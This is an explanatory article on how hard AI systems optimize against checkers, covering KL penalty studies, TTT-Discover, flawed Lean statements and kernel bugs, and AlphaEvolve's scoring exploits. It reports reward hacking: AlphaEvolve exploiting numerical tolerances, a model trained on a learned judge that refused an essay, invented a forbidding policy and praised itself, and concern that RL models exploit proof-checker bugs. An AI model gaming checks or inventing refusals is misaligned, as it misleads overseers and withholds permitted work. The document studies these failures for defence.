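One test was a problem that Erdős posed in 1955. The numbers from 1 to 2n are divided into two sets of equal size, and for each k we count the pairs, one number from each set, whose difference is k. The goal is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n, when n is large. In the two autocorrelation problems, the goal is to find functions that give better bounds in certain inequalities. The reward for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, was based on speed and was zero for incorrect outputs.

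| Task | Better if | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 processor | lower (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
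| TriMul kernel on an A100 processor | lower (microseconds) | 4,532 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |

TTT-Discover set records, as of January 2026, on four of these five tasks. It also matched the best known results for packing circles into a square. On another kernel, which computes part of a DeepSeek language model, it did not clearly beat the best human entry. The kernel competition's organizers praised the TriMul program but warned that its lower numerical precision, though within the rules, could make full workloads unstable.

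Plain resampling did surprisingly well on the Erdős problem, where it beat AlphaEvolve's published result, though with a different language model. It did badly on the kernels, probably because a fast kernel requires many improvements that rarely appear together in one attempt.

### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out why the method worked, Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced parts of it on the H100 kernel. The runtimes below come from their own test system, so they differ slightly from the competition results.

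| Training objective | How it chose an earlier solution | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | Full rule | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best, random 10% of the time | 1,329 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | Full rule | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Full rule | 1,986 |
| No training | Full rule | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Always started afresh | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always started afresh | 5,329 |
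| No training (best-of-25,600) | Always started afresh | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions made the largest difference. With reuse in place, training for the average reward improved the runtime by only 4%, whereas the adaptive entropic objective, which aims at the best result, improved it by 42%. The rule that gave neglected solutions more chances also beat the greedier one by 9%, though a difference this small could be due to luck. The table compares the best kernel from each run on a single task.

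Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not report runs with the most extreme settings, such as learning only from the best attempt or always building on the best solution. They also did no training runs without a KL penalty towards the original model. The comparison supports exploration during the search but doesn't show how much exploration is best. It also doesn't support caution about the score, because the method always returns the highest-scoring solution.

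### Adding uncertainty to the search

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues tried to make the search more varied. They trained five small sets of additional weights, called adapters, on top of one language model. If the five versions predict different continuations, the model probably hasn't learned that kind of solution well. The method gives attempts that contain such disagreements a bonus, which grows with the parameter β. Another training term keeps the adapters from becoming identical.

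The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and only 384 attempts per run. Diversity is the entropy of the types of correct solutions in the last round, where 0 bits means a single type and 1 bit corresponds to two equally common types. A higher reward is better on all four tasks.

| Task | Best reward, TTT-Discover | Best reward, with uncertainty | Diversity, TTT-Discover | Diversity, with uncertainty |
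|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 bits | 1.71 bits |
| Second autocorrelation problem | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 bits | 1.23 bits |
| Erdős overlap problem | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 bits | 1.62 bits |

Diversity roughly doubled on every task, and the best reward rose on three of them. In circle packing, the new method matched the result that TTT-Discover reached with a budget of 25,600 attempts on the same model. When Riaz and colleagues removed the term that keeps the adapters different, disagreement between the adapters almost vanished and the best reward fell back to 2.6302.

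The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single random seed and the gains are all below half a percent. Riaz and colleagues also turned off an early-stopping feature on the two tasks where it lowered the best reward, which may make the method look better than it is. On the first autocorrelation problem, 0.6406 corresponds to a bound of about 1.561, far worse than the 1.505 that the full TTT-Discover run achieved with Qwen3-8B. An advantage in a short run may not last in a longer one. The Erdős result also shows that more variety doesn't always produce a better maximum.

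### No direct test of a quantilizer

A limited search found no experiment that tested a quantilizer on an exact objective. The known tests, including Carey's, use faulty scores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilization in a small grid world with one to four good tiles worth 0.9 each and a corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Quantilization helped. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience, could not overcome the false reward, and neither could a version that chose actions by a Boltzmann-like rule.

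An agent in this world loses little by giving up the highest score, because honest tiles offer almost as much. A theorem prover has no such alternative, since a proof that Lean rejects is worthless to someone who needs a valid one. The performance a quantilizer loses in an exact domain, such as the fall from 100% to 10% in the running example, is therefore derived rather than measured.

The missing experiment matters little for pass/fail scores, because the formula p/q already gives the success rate. It would be more informative for graded scores such as a kernel's speed, where the loss depends on how much better the best candidate is than the next few hundred.

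## Training experiments with and without a KL penalty

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues' programs won more games when the penalty for unusual moves was weaker. Developers who train language models with RLVR also decide whether to use a similar penalty, but theirs applies during training. Some keep it, while others dropped it in 2025, when rule-based checkers began to replace learned reward models for training reasoning models.

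### Where the penalty enters, and why

In GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, a checker scores the answers, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The KL penalty is a separate term that pulls the model's probabilities back towards the reference model's.

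If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the penalty affects the update. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that the developers of Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, leave such groups out of training. They argue that a model learns nothing about the task from these groups and that including them can make training less stable.

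*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says the KL penalty is usually meant to limit reward hacking and to stop the model from drifting away from natural language or forgetting earlier abilities. It also reports, from its own experiments, that the penalty can stabilize training.

A better checker weakens only the first of these reasons. A program that marks mathematics perfectly does not test chemistry, so the model can forget some of its chemistry without its score falling. A practical drawback of the penalty is that the developer has to keep a second model in memory to calculate it.

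### DAPO's argument for leaving it out

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues briefly for removing the KL penalty. When developers train a model on human preferences, they want to change its behaviour without moving it far from the original. A model that learns to reason at length has to move far from the original, so the paper considers the penalty unnecessary.

The argument is plausible, but a model moving far doesn't show that all of the movement is useful, and the published results don't test the argument. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on AIME 2024, a competition for US high-school students. Their first GRPO run scored 30%, and five changes, added one after another, raised the score to 50%. DeepSeek's own model from the same base scored 47%. Removing the KL penalty was not one of the five changes,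 so the results show that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

Several of the five changes repair the score instead of limiting how hard training maximizes it. At first, an answer that ran past the length limit counted as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Ignoring these answers during training raised the result from 30% to 36%. The researchers had also rewritten the problems so that every answer is an integer, because a program can easily misread a complicated formula.

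Without a KL penalty, GRPO's clipping rule still provides some restraint. It removes the incentive to increase the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than a factor of 1 + ε in one round. The KL penalty measures the model's distance from a fixed starting model, while clipping compares the model only with its previous version.

With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one round, and would need about 22 rounds at that rate to reach 0.5. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28, which shortens this to about 16 rounds. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to 1 under either setting, so the old limit mostly slowed unlikely tokens. The looser limit is a form of softening meant to help exploration by keeping the model's answers varied.

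### Two ablations and several omissions

Zhang and colleagues describe two ablations of the KL penalty, which are experiments that remove the penalty and leave the rest of the system unchanged. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open project, the penalty appeared unnecessary for large-scale training and significantly limited how much the model's responses grew in length. Longer responses often accompany better reasoning, but they are not the goal, so the limit on length is weaker evidence against the penalty than a drop in accuracy would be.

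The Skywork-OR1 ablation is more direct. Its developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers to reason. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference quickly fell towards zero, and the AIME 2024 score improved little before levelling off. The developers then chose to train without it. One of the resulting models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, scored 69.8%, up from the starting model's 55.5%. That gain reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't measure the effect of the penalty.

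The survey's summary of these ablations includes no penalty weights and no pairs of scores with and without the penalty. This makes the ablations hard to interpret, because a result at a heavy weight may not hold at a light one. Weights are also hard to compare between algorithms, because some algorithms, such as GRPO, divide rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty.

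Three more projects, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo, left the penalty out and reported strong results. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported substantial improvements. Light-R1's 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 69.7% for the distilled DeepSeek model of the same size, but Light-R1 had also gone through another round of imitation training. Logic-RL trained on a single type of logic puzzle. These results show that a project can do well with or without the penalty, but they provide little evidence about what the penalty contributed.

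### Changing only the weight

Shah and colleagues trained models with KL penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH, using a program that compared the final answer with the answer key.

With the two versions of the KL penalty that trained stably, lower weights gave higher scores, both on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions that were not part of the training. If a heavier penalty protected earlier abilities, it should have led to higher science scores. However, these tests cover only a small part of what a model might forget.

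The KL formula derived earlier explains the drop in performance only at the heaviest weights. At a weight of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, so a problem that the model solves half the time would rise only to 73%. At 0.1, the same problem would reach almost 100%. If a weight of 0.1 still performs worse than 0.05, the penalty probably slows or disturbs learning before the model reaches the optimum. The main runs lasted only 250 steps, so they may have stopped far from it.

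A second experiment compared a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 to no penalty. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to predict a piece of code's output for a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output, without running the code. Training without a penalty gave the best results. These tasks have nearly exact checkers, so the result fits the theory that restraining optimization mainly lowers performance on such tasks.

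### When the penalty is not quite the penalty

Some of the harm in such comparisons may come from the way developers implement the penalty. The exact KL divergence would require adding up every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the responses they have sampled. For each token, let r be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. Two common estimates are

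K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no". It says "yes" with probability 0.8, and the reference model says "yes" with probability 0.5. K1 is 0.47 for a "yes" and −0.92 for a "no", while K3 is 0.095 for a "yes" and 0.58 for a "no". Both average to the true divergence of 0.193 when weighted by the model's probabilities. K3 varies less from sample to sample, which is why many developers prefer it.

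But training uses the slope of the penalty, not its value. The slope shows how the penalty changes as the probability of "yes" rises. Its true value here is 1.39, and because it is positive, training lowers the probability of "yes" towards the reference. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or put it directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and the choice changes the average slope:

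| Estimate and position | Average slope in the example | What happened in Shah and colleagues' training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.88 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward has a negative slope in this example, so it pushes the model away from the reference. A developer who used either might conclude that KL penalties are useless or harmful, when the program never applied the intended penalty.

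K3 in the loss, the standard choice in GRPO, trained stably, but K1 in the reward did better. At a weight of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on the mathematics tests and 19% on the science tests for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. An experiment that compares standard GRPO with training without a penalty therefore doesn't test the best available version of the penalty. In the code experiment, though, the run without a penalty still did better than training with a better-estimated one.

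### Stale samples and a moving reference

The benefit was clearest when the model learned from old samples. Large training runs often save time by having some processors generate responses while others update the model. By the time the model trains on a response, the version that generated it may be several updates old.

Shah and colleagues reproduced this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at three levels of delay for up to 350 steps. Training was unstable without a KL penalty. A penalty with a weight of 0.005 stabilized it when they used the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss. They found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH.

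A weight that small puts practically no limit on the final success rate, since the formula would multiply the odds by e^200. The penalty helped here by making training more reliable. That benefit is no reason to stop short of the highest score, and a developer who uses the penalty this way may well want to maximize the checker's score as hard as possible.

Developers can also periodically reset the reference model to the current model. Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that these resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

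In the running example, training with a penalty weight of 0.2 raises the success rate from 0.1% to only 13%. If the developer then makes this model the new reference and trains again, the odds of success rise by the same factor of 148 as in the first round, and the success rate reaches 96%. A single round at half the weight gives the same result. In general, m rounds, each trained to its optimum, produce the same final policy as one round with a weight of 0.2/m.

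With resets, the penalty therefore mainly limits how fast the model changes. This can prevent sudden, damaging changes, but after enough resets the model may be far from where it started. If the score contains an error, the model has just as much opportunity to exploit it in the end.

### Rewards without a reliable checker

If the KL penalty mainly lowers performance when the checker is good, it might still be worthwhile when the score is poor. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

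Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs. Some versions of the training rewarded the model for confidence in its own answers instead of for passing tests. They measured confidence in four ways and tried each with a KL penalty weight of 0 and of 0.005. The table shows the percentage of correct programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

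| Measure of confidence | Best score, no penalty | Final score, no penalty | Best score, with penalty | Final score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform guess (self-certainty) | 15.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Low entropy over possible tokens | 16.6 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

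The large difference in the first row is misleading because the run without a penalty lasted 200 steps, while the score with a penalty comes from step 80. The other differences are around a point or less. With 279 problems and four attempts at each, random variation alone could produce a standard error of up to about one point.

The KL penalty also failed to stop the model from gaming the reward, and it changed the form of the failure more than it improved the programs. With the penalty, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 1,000 and 1,500, and the model lost much of its step-by-step reasoning. Without it, responses from one version became similarly short, while those from the other three grew to the maximum length.

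When Jin and colleagues used real tests as the reward, the model reached 15.4% accuracy without a KL penalty and kept writing responses of about 5,300 tokens. They also tried making three passes over each batch of samples instead of one. Accuracy rose to 17.7% with real tests and a different clipping setting, but fell from 13.9% to 8.3% with the reward for low entropy. More training on each sample helped with the better reward but hurt with the worse one, though the change in clipping means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harder optimization.

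Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied tasks that have no checker, such as creative writing and general requests. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true objective, and trained smaller judges to predict the 0-to-9 scores it gave example responses. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a small judge and used the large model to assess the results.

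When a 14-billion-parameter judge scored without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the large model's assessments began to fall. The researchers repeated the training with KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking looked similar at all four weights and with no penalty.

An exploit can survive a penalty of this size. Suppose a trick raises the judge's score by 4 points, and the original model uses it once in a million responses. Always using the trick means a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is only 1.4 points if the rewards are not rescaled, so the trick still raises the reward overall. A weight above about 0.29 would remove the incentive to use the trick, but it would also remove the incentive for any honest improvement that is equally rare and raises the judge's score by no more than 4 points.

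The sweep shows that a developer can't assume an ordinary KL weight makes a learned score safe to maximize. It used one starting model and one judge, so it doesn't show that every KL penalty fails. A large enough weight must stop reward hacking, if only because the model hardly changes.

Training with judges that reasoned before scoring didn't solve the problem either. The large model rated the resulting models highly, but many of their responses were tricks. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, one model refused, invented a policy that forbade such essays, and then praised its own refusal. The large model was inclined to give this response full marks. These runs had no KL penalty, and the penalty sweep did not include reasoning judges, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have prevented this trick.

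### What each comparison can show

The studies differ as much in design as in results, and only some isolate the penalty's effect. The controlled comparisons with a known model size used small models, mostly between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The effect may be different in models many times larger.

| Study or project | Source of the reward | Penalty weight | Reported result | What the comparison can show |
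|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Integer answers | None | 50% on AIME 2024 | Training can work without a penalty; no separate test of removal |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Correct answers | Not given in the survey | Penalty restricted response length | An ablation, but length is not accuracy |
| Skywork-OR1 | Rule-based checks | Not given in the survey | AIME 2024 score levelled off with the penalty | An ablation, but of unknown strength |
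| Light-R1, Logic-RL | Rule-based checks | Kept; weight not given in the survey | Substantial improvement | Training can work with a penalty |
| Shah and colleagues, MATH | Answer key | 0.05 to 1 | Lower weights scored higher | Effect of the weight when samples are fresh |
| Shah and colleagues, code prediction | Known inputs and outputs | 0 or 0.1 | No penalty scored highest | Direct cost of a penalty on one task |
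| Shah and colleagues, Countdown | Rules of the puzzle | 0 or 0.005 | Penalty stabilized training | Benefit when samples are old |
| Jin and colleagues | Model's own confidence | 0 or 0.005 | Small, mixed differences | A light penalty does not repair a bad reward |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned judge | 0 to 0.1 | Similar reward hacking throughout | Ordinary weights failed for one model and judge |

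### Variety and repeated attempts

Dymetman was concerned that RLVR can raise single-attempt accuracy while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 26% to 47.5%, but its average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

Even with a perfect checker, training can make a model lose the ability to solve a problem it rarely gets right. With 16 attempts at problem B, there is a 72% chance that none is correct, and then the checker gives no signal. Updates from problem A still change the same network, and they can make the model stop producing the rare correct answers to B.

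The usual KL penalty does little to discourage a model from losing rare answers. If the model drops answers that made up 2% of the reference model's output and scales up the rest, the divergence is ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty therefore preserves common behaviour much better than the rare successes on which pass@k depends at large k.

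A penalty on the divergence in the other direction, KL(reference ‖ model), would become infinite if the model dropped an answer completely. Shah and colleagues show that K3 in the loss acts roughly like this penalty applied one token at a time. In their measurements, K3 in the loss kept the model closer to the reference in this direction, while K1 in the reward led to lower entropy (less varied output) but higher average accuracy. A developer who needs one good answer per question may therefore prefer a different estimate from one who can generate and check hundreds of attempts.

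The researchers reported average accuracy over 32 attempts, which can't confirm such a trade-off. They also cite GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that variety depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities, rather than on the direction of the divergence.

The choice of reward can matter more than either. In Jin and colleagues' main runs, which had no KL penalty, the entropy of the model's responses started at about 1.05. After 100 steps it was still 0.92 with real tests, but between 0.10 and 0.21 with confidence rewards. When the model was rewarded for the gap between its two most likely tokens, its pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% in 25 steps. With a KL penalty, this version ended training with an entropy of 0.32, compared with 0.005 without one, but that was still only about a third of what the model kept when its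 reward came from real tests.

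## Audits of checkers for proofs, constructions and fast code

A longer search is more likely to find a candidate that scores well only because of a mistake in the formal statement, the checker or the timer. In 2026, mathematicians, programmers and benchmark designers found many such mistakes, often with the help of the same AI systems that search for proofs and fast programs.

### Formal statements that say the wrong thing

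AlphaProof and h1 both worked on problems from Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean. Contributors to that collection have fixed 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that don't match their intended meaning. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by where the error arose. In a translation error, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it. In other cases, the informal text is accurate but omits a detail, such as a trivial exception that mathematicians take for granted. Sometimes the informal text is itself wrong.

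Two types of translation error account for 48% and 35% of the fixes, so roughly 240 of the 291 errors were made when someone translated an accurate text into Lean. A reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics can repair these without new research.

An incomplete problem statement can take more work to formalize. Erdős Problem 978 concerns the values f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on of a polynomial f of degree k. The original question was whether infinitely many of these values are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed extra conditions. For example, if the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value, the answer is trivially no, so the revised problem excludes this case.

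The 291 fixes include only errors that somebody noticed. An audit of 100 statements, also in *Formal Conjectures*, found 14 that were unfaithful to the intended problem, including three that weakened the claim. If the sample was random, plausible true rates are 8% to 22% for unfaithful statements and 1% to 8% for weakened ones.

For someone who wants a proof, the weakened statements are the dangerous ones, because a prover can use an unintended extra assumption and pass the check without solving the real problem. A statement that claims too much may be false, and then the prover won't find a proof. But h1 also counts a disproof as a success, and such a statement is easier to disprove. The 3% rate therefore understates the risk for a system that looks for both proofs and disproofs.

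Some weakened statements are harmless. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 at first contained an unintended extra assumption. The AI system Aristotle found a proof that didn't use it, so the proof still held after the assumption was removed.

Faulty statements make up a larger share of a prover's successes than of the collection, because they are often much easier than the conjectures they replace. Suppose 3% of the open problems in a collection are weakened, and a prover can prove 80% of those but only 3.4% of the others, which is about the rate at which h1 settled open problems. Out of 1,000 problems, it would prove about 24 weakened statements and 33 others, so about 42% of its apparent successes would be proofs of the wrong statement. The 80% is an assumption, but the example shows how a small error rate can matter a great deal on hard problems, as it did with false positives.

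### Using proof attempts as audits

Faulty statements are also easier to detect for the same reason. Moalla and colleagues found several when h1 returned short disproofs of supposedly difficult conjectures. One was the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which lacked a hypothesis. The collection's maintainers have since corrected most of the faulty statements that h1 exposed.

Google DeepMind uses this method routinely. AlphaProof runs on new submissions before the maintainers accept them, and automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove statements already in the collection. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

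A proof attempt can expose a mistake only if the mistake makes the statement easy enough to settle, and a conjecture missing an important part can still be too hard for any current prover. Contributors therefore also write small tests of their definitions. Someone who defines perfect numbers might prove that 6 is perfect and 7 is not. The collection contains 2,144 such tests and 608 other supporting statements about definitions, together 36% of its contents. People who know Lean and the relevant mathematics must also review every contribution, though the unfaithful statements in the audit had presumably passed such a review.

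Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because nobody can then adjust the statement to suit the proof. In 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. Formal proofs confirmed both results using statements already in the collection. OpenAI also used the collection's statement for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

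Some problems ask for an answer, such as the smallest number with a certain property, as well as a proof. The collection leaves the answer blank, and a solver has to fill it in and prove it correct. A person still has to judge whether the answer is useful, because a solver could just restate the question by answering "the smallest number with this property", which is correct but uninformative.

Searching less hard would do little about any of these errors. As with false positives, it would reduce good and bad results alike, and the statement would still be wrong. Correcting the statement helps everyone who attempts the problem later. No experiment compares the two remedies, but the maintainers' experience supports searching more and having a person check any result that seems suspiciously easy.

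### The fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A faulty statement is a problem even if Lean works perfectly, and Lean has also had faults. A Lean file can define new notation and run programs while Lean is reading it. Mathematicians find this useful, but someone can also use it to write a file that changes what its theorems appear to state. A tool called comparator guards against this by exporting the finished proof as plain data, which can't run any code, and comparing it with a trusted copy of the original statement.

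Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far. He listed possible tricks ranging from a bug in Lean's kernel to simply placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem, which makes any statement provable.

Several kernel bugs became public the following summer. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect comparator.

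Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, a programming language.

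*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes much of the official account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

The kernel had failed to check part of certain complicated type definitions. Lean checks that part when it processes ordinary source files, so only a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug. This time comparator did not protect users, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026).

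The disproof looks like a deliberate demonstration. It relied on unrelated bugs in two checkers, and de Moura says it was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. A comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that Kumar found the bug and jokingly used it in his company's launch. The company uses Candle, a formally verified checker that Kumar helped write.

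It is less clear how the AI system first found the flaw. Someone had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs appeared around the same time because strong models had become able to find them. The episode is therefore good evidence that AI can help people find kernel bugs, but not that a prover honestly working on Collatz would find one by accident.

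### How far several kernels can help

The fake disproof also tested the usual advice to check important proofs with several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the basic argument that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. Lean's developers run a public website where anyone can submit a kernel. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

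De Moura argues that the advice still holds, because the fake disproof needed two distinct bugs, and the current version of nanoda no longer had one of them. But kernels are not always independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the design.

If two kernels each accept one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. This calculation works for honest mistakes, but not for a proof that someone has built to exploit a different bug in each kernel. A second kernel helps against such a proof only because the attacker has to find two bugs instead of one, and AI systems are making bugs easier to find.

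The August release notes from Lean (2026) list three more definite soundness bugs. One of them also affected comparator unless the user ran an external checker. The same release added several checks that did not fix any known bug.

A sound kernel can't protect users from every fault in the software around it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in a basic function that Lean uses to extract pieces of text. The flaw caused Lean 4.33.1 to display ticks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's researchers found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

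### A bet on whether a false proof will fool experts

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between Max, who researches formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative. The bet is on whether a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours.

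Max expects this to happen because he thinks AI developers have strong financial reasons to train models with rewards from Lean, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks the tricks will be fragile. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code. Lean programmers can automate many such tests. Thomas admits that his argument mostly doesn't apply to misleading formal statements.

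A kernel bug could do more damage in training than in a single search. A search that exploits a bug produces one false result, which people can retract. In training, a trick that proves any statement would earn a reward on every problem, so the model would learn to use it more often. Max says it is unclear whether deliberate searches found all the soundness bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers, or whether some turned up when models hacked their rewards.

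A KL penalty large enough to prevent this would also discourage equally rare valid proofs, the same trade-off as with a learned judge. The Collatz fix made the trick worthless without making valid proofs harder to find, but somebody had to notice the bug first. Comparator protects against some attacks in advance by limiting what a candidate can do to the checker, without limiting the search for valid proofs.

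### Checking a proof that nobody can read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with Claude's help. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read, so a small trick would be easy to hide.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day later. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds details of a separate check by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Together, these checks covered most of the faults found earlier in the year:

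| Possible fault | How people checked for it |
|---|---|
| The statement is weaker than the real hypothesis | Two independent tools confirmed that it matches the definition already in Mathlib |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Sutherland confirmed that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The source files contain malicious code | The communities checked an exported copy that can't run code |
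| One kernel has a bug | Several independent checkers, written in different languages, accepted the proof |
| Ordinary kernels share a flaw | Two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof |

The last safeguard best addresses the July bugs, though a checker with a correctness proof still depends on the hardware and other software that run it. None of these checks limited how hard Claude could search.

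As of 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Even a correct proof must be published and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass, before the institute will consider awarding its million-dollar prize.

### Constructions that exploit a tolerance

Searches for mathematical constructions usually depend on a scoring program written for a single problem, which gets far less scrutiny than Lean's kernel. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting flaws in such programs. In one problem, it had to arrange points so that each had several others at exactly the same distance. The scoring program accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the differences between the distances fell within that margin.

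The same kind of gap appears when a function must be positive everywhere but the program checks it only at selected points. The more AlphaEvolve searches, the more likely it is to find a function that dips below zero between those points. Such a function gets a high score, so AlphaEvolve builds further candidates that exploit the same gap.

Georgiev and colleagues responded by fixing the scores. They recommend exact arithmetic where possible and cautious scoring elsewhere. One of their tests was the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. They counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement, not just at the moments they sampled. With this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known shape.

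This cautious scoring may underestimate a good candidate, but it doesn't require softening the search. AlphaEvolve can still maximize the score at full strength, because a candidate can't gain from what the program has failed to check. The sofa result shows that such a repair can preserve good performance, but one problem isn't enough to tell how often it will.

### Fast code and the choice of baseline

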